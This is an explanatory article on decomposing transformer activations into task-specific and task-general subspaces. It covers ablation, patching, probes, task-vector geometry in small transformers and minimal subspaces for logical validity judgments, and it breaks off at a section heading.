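# Decomposing transformer activations into task-specific and task-general subspaces

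## Activations, subspaces and the meaning of task-specific and task-general

A transformer is a type of neural network used in almost all large language models. The same weights, the numbers set during training, let a model translate a sentence, multiply two numbers or check an argument, depending on the input text. As the model runs, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which mix components useful for the current task with components useful for every task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have tried to separate the two by splitting the space of possible activations into smaller spaces, or subspaces, some of which matter to one task or goal and some to many. Most of this work on language models dates from 2025 and 2026, and it uses tools from linear algebra and a standard of proof from neurology.

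### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of d numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, one of the two open models examined in *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026), has 36 layers and d = 4,096.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in their survey of the field:

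h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the vector between the attention update and the MLP update. The formula omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Because each layer adds its updates to the vector, the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus the sum of all updates so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. An activation, or hidden state, is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token, which is a point in d-dimensional space.

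Subspaces are a natural thing to look for because components add their outputs to the stream. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel inside the attention part, typically operates on only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. What a head writes stays in the stream until a later component cancels it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) traces a connection from one component to a later one exactly when the subspace the first writes to lines up with the subspace the second reads from.

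The architecture permits separate channels, but training may not produce them because many neurons share the residual stream's limited dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### Why directions and not neurons

A single neuron can respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Changing its value then changes behaviour connected with each of them. This was a problem for early studies, which looked for a separate neuron for each concept.

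One reason a neuron can respond to several functions is that the functions use directions at an angle to the neuron axes. Imagine a layer with two neurons, where function A uses the direction (1, 1) and function B uses (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the functions do not interfere. Yet both neurons respond to both functions, so inspecting the neurons one at a time would not reveal the separation. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) build their case on the point that neurons can be mixed even when functions are cleanly separated, as long as the separation runs at an angle to the neuron axes. There is even less reason to favour the axes in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

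The other cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a toy network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, and within a group at most one feature was active at a time. The trained network put the two groups in perpendicular subspaces and gave the features within each group overlapping directions. Their explanation is that features which never occur together can share dimensions with little interference, while features which do occur together interfere unless their directions are perpendicular. If real models behave the same way, we have some reason to expect separate subspaces for things a model must track at the same time, and much less reason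 to expect them for two tasks that never appear in the same prompt.

### Removing a subspace, or removing everything else

A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few chosen directions, and its rank k is the number of independent directions among them. A convenient way to describe a subspace is with an orthonormal basis, which is a set of k vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, written as the columns of a matrix U with d rows. The projection of an activation h onto the subspace is UUᵀh. Uᵀh gives how far h extends along each basis vector, and multiplying by U adds up the basis vectors in those amounts.

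Take d = 3, a subspace of rank 1 with basis vector u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation h = (5, 5, 2). The measurement along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the projection is 7u = (4.2, 5.6, 0). Subtracting it gives the ablated activation:

h − UUᵀh = (0.8, −0.6, 2)

This vector has no component along u. By Pythagoras, the squared length of h (54) is the sum of the squared lengths of the projection (49) and the remainder (5). In an ablation experiment, the researcher replaces h with the remainder while the model is running, and the later layers use the altered vector. If performance on a task collapses, the task depended on that subspace, at least under those conditions. Some experiments remove only a fraction of the projection. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that anything short of full removal is reversible in principle, since the information is still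 present at a smaller magnitude.

Retention is the opposite operation. It keeps the part of the activation inside the subspace and discards the rest, and so asks whether the subspace is sufficient. But what should take the place of the rest? Zero is a poor choice, since a vector of mostly zeros may resemble nothing the later layers have ever received. Kean and Boix-Adsera use m, the average activation over neutral text unrelated to any of their tasks:

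m + UUᵀ(h − m)

With m = (0, 5, 1) in the example, h − m is (5, 0, 1), its component along u is 3, and the result is (1.8, 7.4, 1). This vector has the same component along u as h, which is 7, and matches m in every direction perpendicular to u. Ablation can also be done around the mean, using h − UUᵀ(h − m), which here gives (3.2, 2.6, 2). This sets the component along u to its average and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Studies differ in which ablation they use, and the two can leave the model in quite different states.

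Patching, finally, replaces part of an activation with the matching part from another run. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on the name of a person born in, say, the 1920s, and swapped in the measurement along one direction v from a run on someone born in the 1980s:

h_base + (vᵀh_source − vᵀh_base) v

If the model uses v for birth year, patching should move the decade it predicts from the 1920s towards the 1980s. We can therefore predict what the model will output after patching, whereas with ablation we can predict only that its performance will get worse.

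### When two directions lean towards each other

Ablating one subspace leaves another unchanged if the two are perpendicular. Suppose instead that a model uses direction a = (1, 0, 0) for one task and b = (0.5, 0.866, 0) for another. Both have length 1, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. Ablating a removes from b its projection onto a, which is 0.5a, and leaves (0, 0.866, 0). The second task's signal loses a quarter of its squared length, which falls from 1 to 0.75, and its direction shifts by 30 degrees.

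The share lost is the squared cosine of the angle: half at 45 degrees, a quarter at 60, about 3% at 80 and nothing at 90. Modest damage to the second task after removing a is therefore hard to interpret. The two tasks may share mechanisms, or their directions may simply not be perpendicular. A skewed removal avoids the loss by writing the activation as a multiple of a plus a multiple of b and deleting only the a term. Saha and colleagues allow such skewed coordinates in the loosest of their decompositions. With these coordinates, the researcher must find b as well as a, and the split depends on both.

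### What chance alone produces

In a space of several thousand dimensions, subspaces chosen at random should usually be nearly perpendicular. Finding that the subspaces for two tasks are nearly perpendicular is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps the tasks separate.

If d mutually perpendicular directions are chosen at random, the squared components of an activation along them add up to its squared length. Since all directions are equally likely, each squared component accounts for 1/d of the total on average. A random subspace of rank k therefore captures k/d of the squared length on average, as the *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) explain. With k = 32 and d = 4,096, that is 0.8%, so a typical vector is about 85 degrees from the subspace. A bound in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) implies that a random subspace of this size captures at least double its expected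 share less than 1% of the time.

Real activations closely match the formula. Punglia and colleagues used the same mathematics problems in eleven languages to measure how the activation moves when only the language changes. In Qwen2.5-7B, where d is 3,584, random subspaces of rank 10, 20 and 100 captured 0.28%, 0.56% and 2.76% of that movement, compared with predicted values of 0.28%, 0.56% and 2.79%. A rank-10 subspace fitted to language differences captured 47.9%.

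Random subspaces are easy to beat, even by a wide margin, because activations do not spread evenly over their space. Principal component analysis (PCA) measures this unevenness. It subtracts the average activation, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The first few components usually carry a large share of the variance, so any subspace that includes them will capture a good deal of almost any movement in the activations. Punglia and colleagues ran PCA with no information about language. In another of their models, GLM-Z1-9B, the top ten components captured 34.6% of the language movement on a second set of problems, slightly more than the 32.8% captured by a subspace built from the average activation for each language.

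The same unevenness can also strengthen the evidence that two subspaces are separate. If both come from the high-variance part of the space, they would overlap by chance, so finding them perpendicular is more informative than k/d suggests. In either case, an angle is hard to interpret without knowing the angle between comparable subspaces that have no connection to the tasks.

High variance does not mean importance either. In Llama-2-7B, the leading component had a variance of 25,570 at the layer Emneby and colleagues studied. Among the directions they had fitted to read off the birth year, the one that worked best for changing the predicted birth decade had a variance of 3.83 and overlapped little with that component.

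### Information a model holds but does not use

Many studies find directions with a linear probe. Researchers record activations, label each with a fact (such as the language of the prompt or the birth year of the person named) and fit a weighted sum of the activation's d numbers to predict the label. If the prediction is accurate, the fact is decodable from the activation.

A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can decode from its activations. Emneby and colleagues fitted an ordinary least-squares probe for birth year on 8,000 prompts, and it predicted the year with the lowest error of the methods they compared. But when they patched along the probe's direction, the model's predicted decade missed its target by as much as it did without patching (a mean squared error of 13.7 in both cases). They also fitted a ridge regression probe, which penalizes large weights,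 and chose the strength of the penalty by the effect of patching. This probe predicted the year less well, but patching along its direction reduced the model's error to 7.1. Patching along a direction trained directly on the results of patching reduced it to 6.4.

The least-squares probe predicts the label better but is less effective for intervening on the model because of how it sets its weights. Its weight along each principal component is the component's covariance with the label divided by the component's variance. When the variance is tiny, even a small chance covariance produces a very large weight. The penalty limits these weights by keeping the divisor from getting too small.

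Overfitting partly explains this in Llama-2-7B, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on prompts outside its training set. But the same thing happened in a small transformer for which Emneby and colleagues could enumerate every input of up to eight tokens, which leaves no sampling noise to overfit. The probe there predicted the target almost perfectly, but moving the activation along the probe's directions had almost no effect.

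The mismatch between decodability and causal effect runs in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changed the model's count, even though a probe could barely decode the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could decode it easily, but patching had little effect. This can happen because the residual stream keeps what layers have written to it, so information can remain readable after the last component that uses it.

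Ablating a subspace does not remove all the related information from a model. When Punglia and colleagues removed their rank-10 language subspace, the accuracy of a probe fitted beforehand fell to between 24% and 36% in three of four models. But a new probe, fitted to the ablated activations, identified the language more than 99% of the time. The subspace therefore held some, but far from all, of what the model encodes about language.

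### Task-specific and task-general

For these reasons, the useful definitions are based on intervention. A subspace is task-specific if removing it harms performance on one task or group of tasks but has little effect on others. It is task-general if many different tasks use it, so that removing it harms performance on most of them. The remainder is the part of the activations that a decomposition doesn't assign to any named subspace, and it is rarely empty.

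Whether a subspace counts as task-specific or task-general depends on how we interpret "largely" and "most", and on which tasks we test. Suppose removing a subspace lowers a model's accuracy by 40 points on arithmetic and by 2 points each on translation and recall. The subspace looks specific to arithmetic. If removing it also lowers accuracy on a physics test by 35 points, it looks like a subspace for quantitative reasoning. If accuracy on copying digits falls by 40 points too, the subspace may be involved in writing numbers rather than in reasoning. Testing more tasks can change how we classify the same subspace, so any claim that a subspace is specific or general is relative to the tasks tested.

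Removing a subspace may harm arithmetic more than other tasks simply because arithmetic is fragile and any damage affects it first. Neurologists faced the same problem with brain injuries and addressed it with the double dissociation, in which removing A harms task 1 and spares task 2, while removing B does the reverse. One task being more fragile than the other cannot explain both results.

It is just as necessary to rule out that an ablation hurts performance merely because it removes so much of the activation. *DecodeShare* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each ablation with a control that removes a different subspace, matched either in rank or in the average squared length removed. Matching rank alone is not enough, because ten high-variance PCA directions hold far more of the activation than ten low-variance ones, and removing them might well hurt any task.

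A subspace can also be necessary for a task without being sufficient, or the reverse. A model may still perform the task after losing the subspace because it stores the same information elsewhere. Keeping only a task-specific subspace may not be enough, because the task also depends on general computation that this removes.

### Which task, how to do it, and what to say

Even a clean result leaves open what the subspace does. Given a few pairs of opposites and then the word "hot", the model has to recognize that the task is opposites, work out the opposite of "hot", and output "cold". The subspace could hold the identity of the task, the computation or the answer. Destroying any of these makes accuracy collapse, so a plain ablation cannot distinguish them.

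Patching can show what a subspace carries, at least in an idealised case. Suppose the source run uses the opposites prompt ending in "hot", and the receiving run uses an English-to-French prompt ending in "black", which the model would normally answer with "noir". If the patched subspace carries the identity of the task, the output should become "white". If it carries the answer, the output should be "cold". If it carries an intermediate step of the computation, such as which word the model is working on, the output should be "chaud".

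Kean and Boix-Adsera found a case where the distinction matters. They asked models to judge whether arguments are valid and to reply 1 for valid or 2 for invalid, then searched for small subspaces that preserve this ability. At the last layer they tested in Qwen3-8B, removing such a subspace reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions to zero when the reply had to be 1 or 2, but did not reduce it when the same questions used A or B. The "logic" subspace at this late layer therefore carried the choice between two digits. Without the change of labels, it could easily have been mistaken for part of the model's reasoning.

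The identity of a task has a more exact definition in work on small models. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, train transformers on sequences from hidden sources, and the task is to work out which source produced the sequence. After a long enough context, they propose, the activation comes close to a sum of three terms:

activation ≈ overall mean + task vector + encoding of the current token

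The task vector is the average activation for one source minus the average over all sources. In one setting, each source is a table of next-symbol probabilities, with one row for each current symbol. The task vector identifies the table and the current token identifies the row, so the prediction depends on both. The same task vector therefore goes with a different prediction for each row.

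## Separate subspaces for familiar and unfamiliar tasks in small transformers

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", it continues with "Cairo". Yan and colleagues credit the idea of a task vector to Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), who found that a middle-layer activation on such a prompt contains a component that encodes the task and steers the model towards the right answer.

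Todd and colleagues (2024) built a related object, the function vector, from the outputs of individual attention heads. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers collect prompts that the model answers correctly and average each head's output at the last token. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts' examples so that the examples no longer reveal the task, replace one head's output with its average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects (20 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model). Adding it to the residual stream can make the model perform the task on a prompt that contains no examples.

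### The same task in another format

A function vector changes with how the prompt presents a task, so it does not encode the task in the abstract. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations between words, such as antonyms and past tenses, from open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice prompts. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question.

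The two kinds of vectors affect the model's output differently. Opiełka and colleagues added antonym vectors to Llama 3.1 70B as it processed a prompt ending in "salty". The prompt mixed antonym examples with French translation examples. The vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts raised the probability of the first tokens of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised that of an opening bracket. They also built vectors from a different set of heads, chosen because their outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. These vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. The top five heads of the two kinds did not overlap in any of the four models tested.

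Davidson and colleagues compared giving a model examples of a task with giving it written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". The 20 most important attention heads for examples and the 20 for instructions had only 7 in common in two 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and only 4 in two 8-billion-parameter ones. Adding both the example vector and the instruction vector usually worked better than adding one. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so the gain is poor evidence that the two carry different information.

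A function vector for a task in one format therefore can't be assumed to work in another until someone shows that it does. Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by training small transformers on tasks with a single format. They also know exactly which task produced each sequence.

### Rolling dice, fitting lines and following chains

The simplest task is a biased die. Each die is a list of six probabilities, and a sequence is a series of independent rolls. In the linear regression task, the hidden source is a list of six weights, and the sequence alternates between an input vector x and an output y, which is the weighted sum of x's entries plus noise. In the Markov chain task, the source is a table of next-symbol probabilities, so each symbol depends on the one before it. The transformers have 6 layers (16 for regression) and d = 128.

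The familiar tasks are three sources that supply 90% of the training sequences. A pool of up to 1,024 minor sources supplies the remaining 10%. Unfamiliar tasks are new sources, drawn from the same distribution as the others but absent from training. Yan and colleagues call them out-of-distribution, which slightly overstates their novelty, since the model has trained on other sources of the same kind.

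There are two good ways to predict the next roll. Suppose the training data contained only a fair die and a loaded one that rolls a six half the time and each other number a tenth of the time. After the rolls 6, 6, 2, Bayes' rule gives the loaded die a probability of 84%. Weighting the two dice by their probabilities puts the chance of another six at 45%. Yan and colleagues call this Bayesian task retrieval. Their second method, extrapolative task learning, uses only the counts of each number rolled, not the particular dice from training. If all possible dice were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a six is (2 + 1) / (3 + 6), or 33%.

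Retrieval needs less evidence than counting when the die is familiar, but it fails on a die unlike any in training. After 20 fours in a row, retrieval would select the fair die and give another four a 17% chance, while counting would give it 21/26, or 81%.

### Mixing weights that follow the evidence

After a long context, the activation contains a single task vector. Early in a sequence the source is still uncertain, and Yan and colleagues propose that the activation then contains a mixture of them:

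activation ≈ overall mean + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + encoding of the current token

Here θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the task vectors, and the weights β are never negative and add up to 1. Because each task vector is a difference from the average over tasks, the three sum to zero. They form the corners of a triangle in a plane, which we call the task plane. Equal weights put the activation at the centre of the triangle, and certainty about one task puts it at a corner.

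The stronger proposal is that the weights match the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each source given the sequence so far. Since the sources are known, Yan and colleagues could compute the posterior exactly and compare it with the weights. In a Markov model trained only on the three familiar tasks, the weights accounted for 98% of the variance in the posterior on held-out data. Replacing the task vectors with random vectors of the same length reduced this to 16%.

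They then moved the activation to randomly chosen points in the triangle and checked whether the output matched the mixture of tasks at that point. In the Markov model, the mismatch (measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions) fell from 0.23 to 0.06. As a control, they used the same plane but assigned its corners to the wrong tasks, and the mismatch stayed between 0.14 and 0.20. This is strong evidence because it confirms a specific prediction about the output for each position in the plane, and damaging the model could not produce that result.

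### Why a plane is too small for new tasks

A plane has two dimensions. Describing an arbitrary die takes five numbers, since the six probabilities must add up to 1. If the activations for all possible dice stayed in the task plane, dice with quite different probabilities would have to share nearly the same activation, and no smooth readout could then predict all of them well. Yan and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For at least some unfamiliar tasks near any given one, the distance between the activation and the task-vector subspace (shifted to account for the current token) is at least

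(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d₀/k) − 1)

where d₀ is the number of independent ways in which the correct prediction can vary, k is the dimension of the task-vector subspace, δ is the model's prediction error, and L limits how fast the output can change as the activation moves. The constants c and C depend on the local geometry. When d₀ is much larger than k, the subtracted term almost vanishes and the activation has to leave the subspace.

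In the dice and Markov experiments, however, d₀ is 5 and k is 2, so the subtracted term is about C/4.7. The definitions of the constants imply that the preceding term is at most C/8, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The counting argument still makes it plausible that unfamiliar tasks need more room, but only experiments can show whether these models use it. The theorem also doesn't restrict the angle at which an activation leaves a plane, and Yan and colleagues note that nothing in the proof forces it to be a right angle.

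### Many rare tasks push the subspaces apart

Yan and colleagues compare each model's predictions with those of ideal retrieval and ideal counting to see which strategy it uses. The models end up closer to retrieval when there are few minor tasks and closer to counting when there are many. In the Markov model, the switch comes at about 150 minor tasks.

The geometry changes along with the behaviour. Early in training, the task plane accounts for much of the activation on unfamiliar sequences, whatever the number of minor tasks. Its share remains large if there are few minor tasks, but falls towards zero during training if there are many. The model therefore learns the separation, and does so only from sufficiently varied data.

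The minor tasks always share 10% of the training data, so adding more of them leaves less data for each. To separate the two factors, Yan and colleagues held the data per minor task constant. The Markov model then kept using retrieval at every number of minor tasks up to 256, although in the original setup it had already switched to counting by then. Making the model wider only delayed the switch, from about 32 minor tasks at d = 32 to about 390 at d = 512. Models seem to learn to count when they see each task too rarely to memorize it, and the number of tasks seems to matter mainly because it reduces the data per task.

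Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar transition in two-layer transformers trained on varying numbers of Markov chains with ten symbols. When the number of chains is below a threshold, the model memorizes them. Above it, the model learns to generalize to new chains. If the number is also below a second, higher threshold, the model later abandons that solution and memorizes the training chains instead.

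Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuits. The generalizing model finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and identifies which symbols followed them. The memorizing model combines information from the whole sequence to represent which chain produced it, and later layers use this representation to retrieve that chain's probabilities. Gibson and colleagues attribute the higher threshold to a limit on how many chains the network can encode, so they give capacity a larger role than Yan and colleagues do. The two accounts are compatible if scarce data determines what a model learns at first and capacity determines what it can memorize eventually, but neither study settles whether this is the case.

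### Removing one subspace and then the other

If the two strategies use separate subspaces, removing either one should harm only the tasks that depend on it. One subspace is the task plane. To find the other, which we can call the context subspace, Yan and colleagues searched the space perpendicular to the task plane and to most of the directions that encode the current token. They looked for a few directions (six for dice and Markov chains, two for regression) such that suppressing them most increased the model's loss on minor tasks. The search used no data from the familiar tasks, and Yan and colleagues measured the effects on fresh sequences.

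They report each effect as a share of the in-context gain, which is how much the loss normally falls as the model sees more of the sequence. An effect of 100% means the intervention removes the entire gain. The figures are averages over a band of middle layers.

| Experiment | Task plane suppressed: familiar tasks | Task plane suppressed: unfamiliar tasks | Context subspace suppressed: familiar tasks | Context subspace suppressed: unfamiliar tasks | Random directions suppressed |
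|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice (layers 1–4) | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% | 3% |
| Markov chains (layers 2–4) | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% | 3% |
| Linear regression (layers 9–12) | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% | 2% |

This is a large double dissociation, so the fragility of one group of tasks cannot explain it. Yan and colleagues had chosen the layers partly by where the interventions worked best, so they repeated the dice and Markov experiments with the layers fixed in advance and three new random seeds. Suppressing the task plane then reduced the gain on familiar tasks by 177% in the dice experiment and 130% in the Markov experiment, and the dissociation appeared in every seed. The size of the regression effect is less certain, because the layer-by-layer results show unfamiliar tasks losing 130% to 175% of their gain in the same layers for which the main results give an average loss of 85%.

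The random directions match the context subspace in rank but not in how much of the activation they contain, so some of the gap between 3% and 96% could reflect the amount removed. That would not explain why the removal barely affects familiar tasks.

### How a loss can exceed 100%

Suppose a model's loss on a familiar die is 1.8 at the start of a sequence and 1.2 after it has seen many rolls, a gain of 0.6. An intervention that raises the loss from 1.2 back to 1.8 removes 100% of the gain. A figure of 211% means the loss has risen to about 2.5, so the model would do better with no context. The percentage has no upper limit, because a model that confidently predicts the wrong outcome can have an arbitrarily high loss.

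Deleting the task information alone should not make a model confidently wrong, but Yan and colleagues went further. They subtracted γ times the projection onto the task plane, with γ set to 1.5 for dice, 2 for regression and 2.5 for Markov chains. Setting γ to 1 would be ordinary ablation, while any larger value reverses the component.

In the triangle, an activation at the corner for task A equals θ_A, if we ignore any part of the overall mean that lies in the plane. Subtracting its component once moves it to the centre, where all three tasks have equal weight. Subtracting the component 1.5 times leaves −0.5θ_A, which equals 0.5θ_B + 0.5θ_C because the task vectors sum to zero. This is the midpoint between the other two corners, so the activation has gone from encoding "certainly A" to encoding "B or C, and certainly not A". Factors of 2 and 2.5 push it outside the triangle, to points that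 don't correspond to any mixture of the three tasks.

The table therefore shows that the subspaces affect different tasks, but it overstates the effect of ordinary removal. Yan and colleagues also used ordinary removal on a single direction perpendicular to the task plane, in models trained on Markov chains with eight symbols. For the simplest chains, this raised the loss on unfamiliar tasks by at most 0.03 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), compared with 0.003 for familiar tasks at the same layer. When each symbol depended on the previous three, the increases were 0.28 and 0.002. Ordinary removal therefore still affects unfamiliar tasks more than familiar ones, though removing one direction has very little effect for the simplest chains.

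### Is the right angle built in?

In the ablation experiment, Yan and colleagues looked for the context subspace only among directions perpendicular to the task plane, so the subspace they found had to be perpendicular to it. This constraint probably also helps preserve performance on familiar tasks, since it protects the plane they depend on, but it does not guarantee that.

A second search in the Markov model, with no restriction on direction, provides independent evidence. Yan and colleagues looked for the two directions that most affected the loss on unfamiliar tasks and measured their overlap with the task plane as the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. An overlap of 1 means the subspaces coincide, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 128 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.016 by the k/d rule. From layer 2 onwards, the measured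 overlap was between 0.004 and 0.025, within the range expected by chance.

Chance-level overlap would be weak evidence of separation on its own, but here the overlap started higher and training reduced it. Early on, it was 0.08 to 0.14 at the tracked layer, five to nine times the chance level, and it fell to chance as the model learned to handle unfamiliar tasks. Yan and colleagues tentatively suggest, but have not tested, that later layers read the task plane as a set of probabilities over familiar tasks, so anything else stored there would corrupt those predictions.

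The task plane also carries information when the model works on an unfamiliar chain. The transition frequencies in the sequence predict the activation's position in the plane fairly well (R² = 0.49, against 0.05 for random perpendicular directions), and this position appears to encode which familiar chains the new one resembles. In the first four layers, a linear probe for those frequencies picks out a subspace that contains most of the task plane. The model's predictions on unfamiliar chains depend on directions outside the plane, so relying on the probe would lead to the mistaken conclusion that familiar and unfamiliar tasks share a subspace.

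### What the context subspace holds

In the dice model, the context subspace increasingly tracks how often each number has come up. In the later layers of the Markov model, it tracks how often each symbol has followed the current one. These frequencies summarize the context, but they are also nearly the same as the predictions that counting would make. Regression separates the two, because the estimated weights, which describe the task, differ from the weighted sum for the current input, which is the answer. In the regression model, the subspace tracks the answer closely, with R² reaching 0.83, and hardly tracks the weights.

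At least in regression, the context subspace seems to hold the model's provisional answer. It may therefore not represent unfamiliar tasks the way the task plane represents familiar ones. Familiar tasks could be unaffected because, in the middle layers, the model has not yet turned the task's identity into an answer.

The results near the output fit this reading. Suppressing the context subspace in the last layer reduces the gain on familiar tasks by about 80% in the dice model and about 113% in the Markov model, where the reduction is larger than for unfamiliar tasks. By that layer, both strategies feed into the same output, and the residual stream mostly encodes the prediction. The division between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is present in the middle of the network and disappears at the end. In regression, it is also absent from the earliest layers.

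### Brackets, where no task vector forms

In all three tasks, predicting the next token requires only the source and the current token, so the model can compress a long context into a belief about the source. Yan and colleagues found that the same approach works when the next token depends on up to the last ten tokens, the most they tested, as long as the analysis takes all of those tokens into account.

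On a language of balanced brackets, the model's activations never settle into the sum of a fixed task vector and a token encoding. Each source is a string of 20 correctly matched brackets, scattered in order among random filler symbols. Knowing which bracket may come next can require the whole history of brackets. The model stores this history, which explains all but 2% to 4% of the variation in its activations. The number of brackets still open, a more compact summary, leaves 58% to 84% unexplained, depending on the layer.

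Averaging the activations for any task gives a task vector, but for the brackets that average does not describe any single activation well. This matters for extending the results to natural language, which is full of dependencies with no fixed length.

### Pretrained language models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The familiar tasks were 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as translating into French and naming a country's capital. The unfamiliar tasks used odd transformations, such as capitalizing a word's last letter or spelling the answer backwards. Yan and colleagues built a subspace from the task vectors of the 12 familiar tasks and measured how much of the variation in activations on new prompts it explained.

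Each model's best layer was between 41% and 71% of the way through the network. At that layer, the subspace explained 51% to 70% of the variation for familiar tasks, but at most 12% for unfamiliar tasks in 11 of the models. In the exception, Gemma-3-4B, it explained 41% for unfamiliar tasks, but it also explained 38% for ordinary prose without a task, so most of the overlap is unrelated to tasks.

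These numbers are weaker evidence of two strategies than they may appear, because the subspace was fitted only to the familiar tasks and would naturally explain them better. A thirteenth familiar task, such as naming a country's currency, might also fall outside it. Comparing such a task with the odd ones would show whether familiarity matters or only inclusion in the fit.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, find a different division of labour in pretrained models. Some attention heads push the activation towards the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and largely different heads push it towards the correct label. Their task subspace consists of output directions for the label words, so it does not correspond to the task plane.

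The closest parallel to the mixing weights comes from a test with personas. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 first-person statements typical of one of three personas (psychopathy, interest in science or agreeableness) and asked it for another. They expressed the activation as a mixture of three persona vectors. With psychopathic statements, the weight on psychopathy started at one third, as it must when there is no evidence, and rose to 0.60 after 16 statements and 0.95 after 128. When they mixed psychopathic statements with statements about science, the weight closely followed the proportions (a correlation of 0.985). In a separate test with yes-or-no questions, the weights also correlated with the model's tendency to answer as the persona would (0.92).

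Nobody knows the true posterior over personas in a pretrained model, so these weights can't be compared with it. The weights change with the evidence and with the model's answers, but Yan and colleagues did not intervene on the activations of any pretrained model, so they have not shown that the answers depend on the weights.

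## A subspace of one or two dimensions for judging logical arguments

Yan and colleagues knew which sources had produced their training sequences, so they could say in advance what a task subspace should contain. Nobody has such a description for a pretrained language model, so Kean and Boix-Adsera start from behaviour. They take one ability, judging whether a short argument is valid, and search each layer for the smallest subspace that preserves it when the rest of the layer's activation is discarded. They call this a minimal viable subspace. The idea comes partly from neuroscience, where Kean and others had described a human brain network for formal reasoning. Kean and Boix-Adsera conclude that language models also have a "functionally localizable core machinery for logic", which is a strong way to describe the effect they found, although the effect is large.

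### Searching for the smallest sufficient subspace

To search for the subspace, the researchers first choose a layer and a rank k. At every token of the prompt, they apply retention around the neutral mean, replacing the activation h with m + UUᵀ(h − m), and then run the later layers as usual. With k = 1, only one number per token passes to the later layers.

The directions in U start out random, within the span of the first 2,048 principal components. Training then adjusts them for 1,600 steps, with the model's weights fixed, to keep the altered model's next-token probabilities after the prompt close to the intact model's, as measured by KL divergence. The divergence is ln 2, about 0.69, if the intact model gives one answer a probability of 1 and the altered model splits its probability evenly between that answer and another.

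Training needs no answer key, because the target is whatever the intact model would have answered, mistakes included. Nor does the researcher have to name a variable to look for, as in distributed alignment search, a related method. Kean and Boix-Adsera repeat the search at several ranks and at 15 depths in each model. They then score each subspace by recovery:

recovery = (accuracy with only the subspace − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

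If the intact model scores 99%, the altered one 96% and guessing 50%, recovery is 0.46/0.49, or 94%.

The ablation, also around the mean, reuses the same directions with no further training. This is a strength of the method because, unlike the search for the context subspace in small transformers, the search for these directions never measures the effect of removing the subspace. Any selective damage is therefore something the training did not aim for.

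The search can miss a smaller subspace, so the rank it finds is only an upper bound. In Qwen3-8B, a single coordinate carries 99.98% of the variance around the mean from layer 6 onwards, and training stalled near ln 2 between layers 6 and 14. When Kean and Boix-Adsera forced the subspace at layer 6 to include two fixed coordinates, without raising its total rank, the divergence fell from about 0.67 to 0.0034, so the stall did not mean that the rank was too low.

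### Four forms of argument

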